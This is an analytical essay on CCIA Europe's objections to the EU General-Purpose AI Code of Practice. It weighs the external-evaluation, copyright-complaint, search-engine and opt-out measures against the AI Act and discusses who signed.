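CCIA Europe began objecting to the Code's content six months before it asked for a pause. Its main complaint, which barely changed from draft to draft, was that the drafters were adding duties that the AI Act does not contain. This was true of some measures but not others.

### The objection from draft to draft

The second draft came out on 19 December 2024. In a release that day, *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), CCIA Europe said the draft revived ideas that legislators had "explicitly rejected" when they negotiated the Act, including mandatory third-party assessment and different treatment for smaller and larger developers. It also said the copyright measures went far beyond the Act's agreed scope. De Champris added that the draft endangered trade secrets and the models' security, and warned that developers might not sign.

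The complaint about company size was weak, because Article 56 says reporting commitments in a code must "reflect differences in size and capacity between various participants", so the drafters had to make some distinction. The complaint about third-party assessment was stronger, because the Act does not require outside assessors. It is hard to check what the legislators rejected, since the final negotiations took place behind closed doors.

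The third draft, in March 2025, dropped the performance indicators and had 18 commitments, 16 of them only for systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *Commitments, Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). De Champris saw "limited progress" but still objected to external risk assessments and to the copyright and transparency measures, Kroet reported in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*. DOT Europe, another lobby group for internet companies, told Kroet that the Act did not require third-party assessment.

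In May, CCIA Europe and nine other associations repeated the point in a joint statement, EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action*. They also complained that reporting requirements were complex and that the Code's effect on companies that build on other firms' models was unclear.

The final Code had 12 commitments, ten of them in the Safety and Security chapter. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the drafters had cut much of the detail on what a company's risk framework must contain and relied more on general principles. CCIA Europe acknowledged that the safety measures were clearer but still called them "overly prescriptive", citing external evaluations as an example. It said the copyright section had become worse, with "new disproportionate measures" on complaints, search engines and opt-outs.

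At least two of these measures were not new. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released* (2024) had already described a contact point for rightsholders' complaints and a measure to protect websites' visibility in search engines. The complaints measure was also in the second and third drafts, according to the European Commission's *Copyright, Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final text omits a measure in the third draft on protected content that a company had not crawled from the web itself. But the copyright section became stricter in one respect. Earlier drafts included promises of "best efforts" to respect rightsholders' wishes, and the final version drops that qualification.

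The table compares the four measures that CCIA Europe singled out in July with the Act.

| Measure | Final Code | Exceptions or limits | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluations | Commitment | Models no riskier than an accepted one; no qualified evaluator found (before release only) | Permits them but does not require them |
| Complaint handling for rightsholders | Commitment | Manifestly unfounded complaints; identical complaints already answered | No provision |
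| Search engines | Encouragement only | Only for companies that run or control one | No provision |
| New opt-out methods | Commitment to follow accepted methods; encouragement to help develop them | Methods without a formal standard or wide adoption and agreement | Requires providers to identify and respect opt-outs |

### External evaluations

Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluations of systemic-risk models but does not mention outside evaluators. They appear only in Recital 114, which refers to testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own.

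The Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) made this option a commitment. Before releasing a model, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. The signatory must give the evaluators adequate access, information, computing power and time, which for most risks means at least 20 business days.

A company that cannot find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one if it started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the search and the evaluation each take 20 business days, together they take eight weeks, although a company can do both while preparing the release.

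A company also does not need external evaluation for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with one that has already passed the full assessment or was on the market before the Code. The new model must not score materially higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no change that would materially increase the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, but a new flagship that is much better at hacking would not, at least for the risk of cyberattacks.

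After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The exemption for similarly safe models still applies, but the exemption for a failed search for evaluators does not.

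CCIA Europe had a good case on this measure. The legislators let companies choose between internal and external testing, and the Code removes that choice for most models that advance the state of the art. The Code's defenders can reply that someone has to decide when external testing is "appropriate", and that the release of a more capable model is an obvious time for it. A developer also has a commercial reason not to search too thoroughly for dangers in its own product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already include external evaluations in their risk assessments before release, so it is easier to argue that state-of-the-art testing includes them. This argument is weaker for outsiders' free access after release, because Recital 114 mentions monitoring of models on the market, but not by outsiders.

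De Champris's warning about security also had some basis, since criminals would most like to have the version without safeguards. The Code therefore requires evaluators to have information security procedures, and it lets companies apply different security measures to that version and give fewer evaluators access to it.

### The copyright measures

EU copyright law allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rightsholder has opted out. The copyright policy that Article 53 requires must provide for identifying and respecting these opt-outs.

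The article does not mention complaints. In the Code's Copyright chapter, signatories commit to naming a contact point, letting rightsholders submit complaints electronically, and handling those complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. The Code sets no deadline and provides no appeal. Rightsholders can complain through this channel only about a company breaking its commitments under the chapter.

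The Act does create a complaints procedure for companies that build on a GPAI model. They can complain to the Commission if they think the model's provider has broken the rules, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. This supports CCIA Europe's argument, because the legislators could have given rightsholders a similar right and did not. Still, a contact form at the company is a much smaller measure than a right to complain to a regulator. The form is also a sensible part of a copyright policy, since a publisher may notice before the developer that a crawler has ignored an opt-out.

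CCIA Europe was wrong to call the provision on search engines "specific requirements". Some publishers fear that blocking a company's AI crawler will also remove their pages from its search results, and the Code only encourages signatories with a search engine to prevent this. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so a later version could turn the encouragement into a commitment. The Commission would then have to invite companies to sign again.

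The opt-out measure is the closest of the four to the Act. Signatories commit to obeying robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website crawlers should not visit. They also commit to following other machine-readable opt-out methods, such as image metadata. These methods must either come from an international or European standards body or be technically workable, widely adopted by rightsholders and agreed in EU-level discussions. Helping to develop new methods is voluntary.

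Article 53 already requires providers to respect opt-outs with "state-of-the-art technologies", so CCIA Europe had little reason to say this went beyond the Act. But it was right that the process is vague. The Code does not define how many rightsholders must adopt a method or who decides that the parties have agreed on it. A company that signs is also promising to follow methods that may not exist yet.

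### Scope, detail and cost

CCIA Europe's July statement combined three complaints that each need different evidence. A measure is outside the Act if no duty in the Act supports it. The complaint-handling measure comes closest to being outside the Act, although one can defend it as part of a copyright policy. External evaluation before release is better described as a stricter version of an existing duty.

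The Code's level of detail is in itself a weak reason to object to it, because the legislators wanted codes to supply what the Act leaves out. For example, Article 55 requires providers to assess "possible systemic risks" but doesn't list them. The Code lists four that every signatory must examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This is the kind of guidance that CCIA Europe said was missing when it asked for a pause, though a company may find it too prescriptive.

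Whether a measure goes beyond the Act is a separate question from whether it costs too much. CCIA Europe called the burden disproportionate but gave no estimate of it. External evaluations are probably the most expensive of the four measures, since the developer has to supply computing power, engineering support and several weeks of access. A complaints channel should cost much less, unless rightsholders send a very large number of complaints.

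### Voluntary signing and the adequacy assessment

Defenders of the Code reply that it cannot extend the Act because nobody has to sign it. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) described the Code as a voluntary tool not meant to impose anything new. The chairs of the safety working groups called their chapter "a way of complying" with some of the Act's duties, which allows for other ways.

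This is legally correct, but it does not fully answer CCIA Europe's claim. The Commission suggests comparing other methods with the Code, so a developer that relied only on internal testing might have to explain why that was as good as external evaluation, even though the Act gives neither method priority.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission published its opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The member states' AI Board reached the same conclusion in a separate assessment, as Digital Policy Alert recorded.

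These assessments do not refute CCIA Europe's objection either. Article 56 required the AI Office and the Board to check whether the Code covers the Act's duties, so a code that covered every duty and added more could still pass. Article 56 also says codes should cover "at least" those duties, which is the best textual argument that the drafters could go further. But the phrase may only set a minimum, without permitting them to add whatever they liked. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how far the Act's duties extend.

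### Whether signing is a disadvantage

CCIA Europe's claim that signatories are worse off than non-signatories is hard to defend for the largest developers. A company that does not sign avoids committing to external evaluations and a complaints channel, but the AI Office may then request access to its models more often, so the regulator could end up examining them instead of outside testers. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

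The leniency for early signatories has since expired, and the Commission can now fine them as well. Signing probably still saves work for a developer that already pays for external testing. CCIA Europe's claim would hold for a company that did much less than the Code requires and persuaded the AI Office that this was enough.

Among the association's members, Amazon and Google signed the whole Code and Meta refused, saying that the Code restricted innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews (2025). Apple is not on the Commission's current list of signatories either, but that does not show whether it objected to the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, thereby accepting external evaluations and rejecting the copyright measures, and called the rest of the Code "overreach", as TechInformed reported.

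The number of full signatories has fallen since 2025, from 28 in an older version of the list to 21 in the current one. Eight names have disappeared, none of them a leading model developer, and one is new.

The signatures show that de Champris was too pessimistic in December 2024 when he said that adherence was "seriously at risk", although the drafters shortened the Code before companies had to decide. Google, which runs the largest search engine, signed despite the search provision. The signatures are poor evidence that the burden is light, because a company may sign if it expects the alternative to be worse, and the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal is equally poor evidence that the burden is too heavy, since Meta must meet the same duties under the Act without the Code.

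### Critics who wanted a stricter Code

Rightsholders thought the drafts required too little. In January 2025, 15 of their organisations warned the Commission that the draft contradicted copyright law. After the third draft, Iacob Gammeltoft of News Media Europe, which represents 2,700 news brands, told Kroet that having no code might be better. He thought promising "best efforts" was not enough, because copyright law obliges companies to obtain lawful access. The final text met part of this criticism by dropping that phrase from the section that CCIA Europe said had become worse.

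Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen that the third draft had made the assessment of some risks to fundamental rights and democracy "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights, so on this point the draft arguably fell short of the Act. The final Code requires signatories to consider such risks, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, but does not list them among the four that every signatory must treat as systemic, though one of the four, harmful manipulation, covers some of them.

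Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in *Coded for privileged access* that large companies had privileged access to the drafting. Model providers did have their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants met the chairs in plenary sessions where few people could speak. The Act gives some support for this arrangement, since under Article 56 providers may "participate" in drawing up a code and civil society "may support the process". Only providers can sign the Code, too. Their access may have helped make the final Code shorter and less specific, but the Code kept external evaluations and complaint handling, which the industry opposed to the end.

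### Demands to change the Act itself

Some of CCIA Europe's objections were to the Act itself, so no version of the Code could have resolved them. In its November 2025 response to the AI Omnibus proposal, CCIA Europe called the compute threshold for systemic risk "outdated" and wanted it raised, without proposing a figure. The Commission must already adjust the threshold when technology changes. Raising it would exempt some developers from the systemic-risk duties, and so from any need for the Code's external evaluations.

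The association also wanted to change the Act's wording on copyright outside the EU. Under Recital 106, anyone who sells a GPAI model in the EU should have a policy for respecting opt-outs, wherever the training took place. A company that trained its model in Virginia would be expected to respect a French newspaper's opt-out even if American law allowed the copying. The aim is to stop developers from gaining an advantage by training in countries with laxer rules, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025).

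CCIA Europe said the wording conflicted with EU and international principles. Copyright is normally territorial, so each country's law governs copying within its borders. But one can also read the recital as a condition for selling in the EU, like safety rules for imported toys. On that reading, it does not make the copying in Virginia illegal. The AI Omnibus left the copyright duty in Article 53 unchanged.
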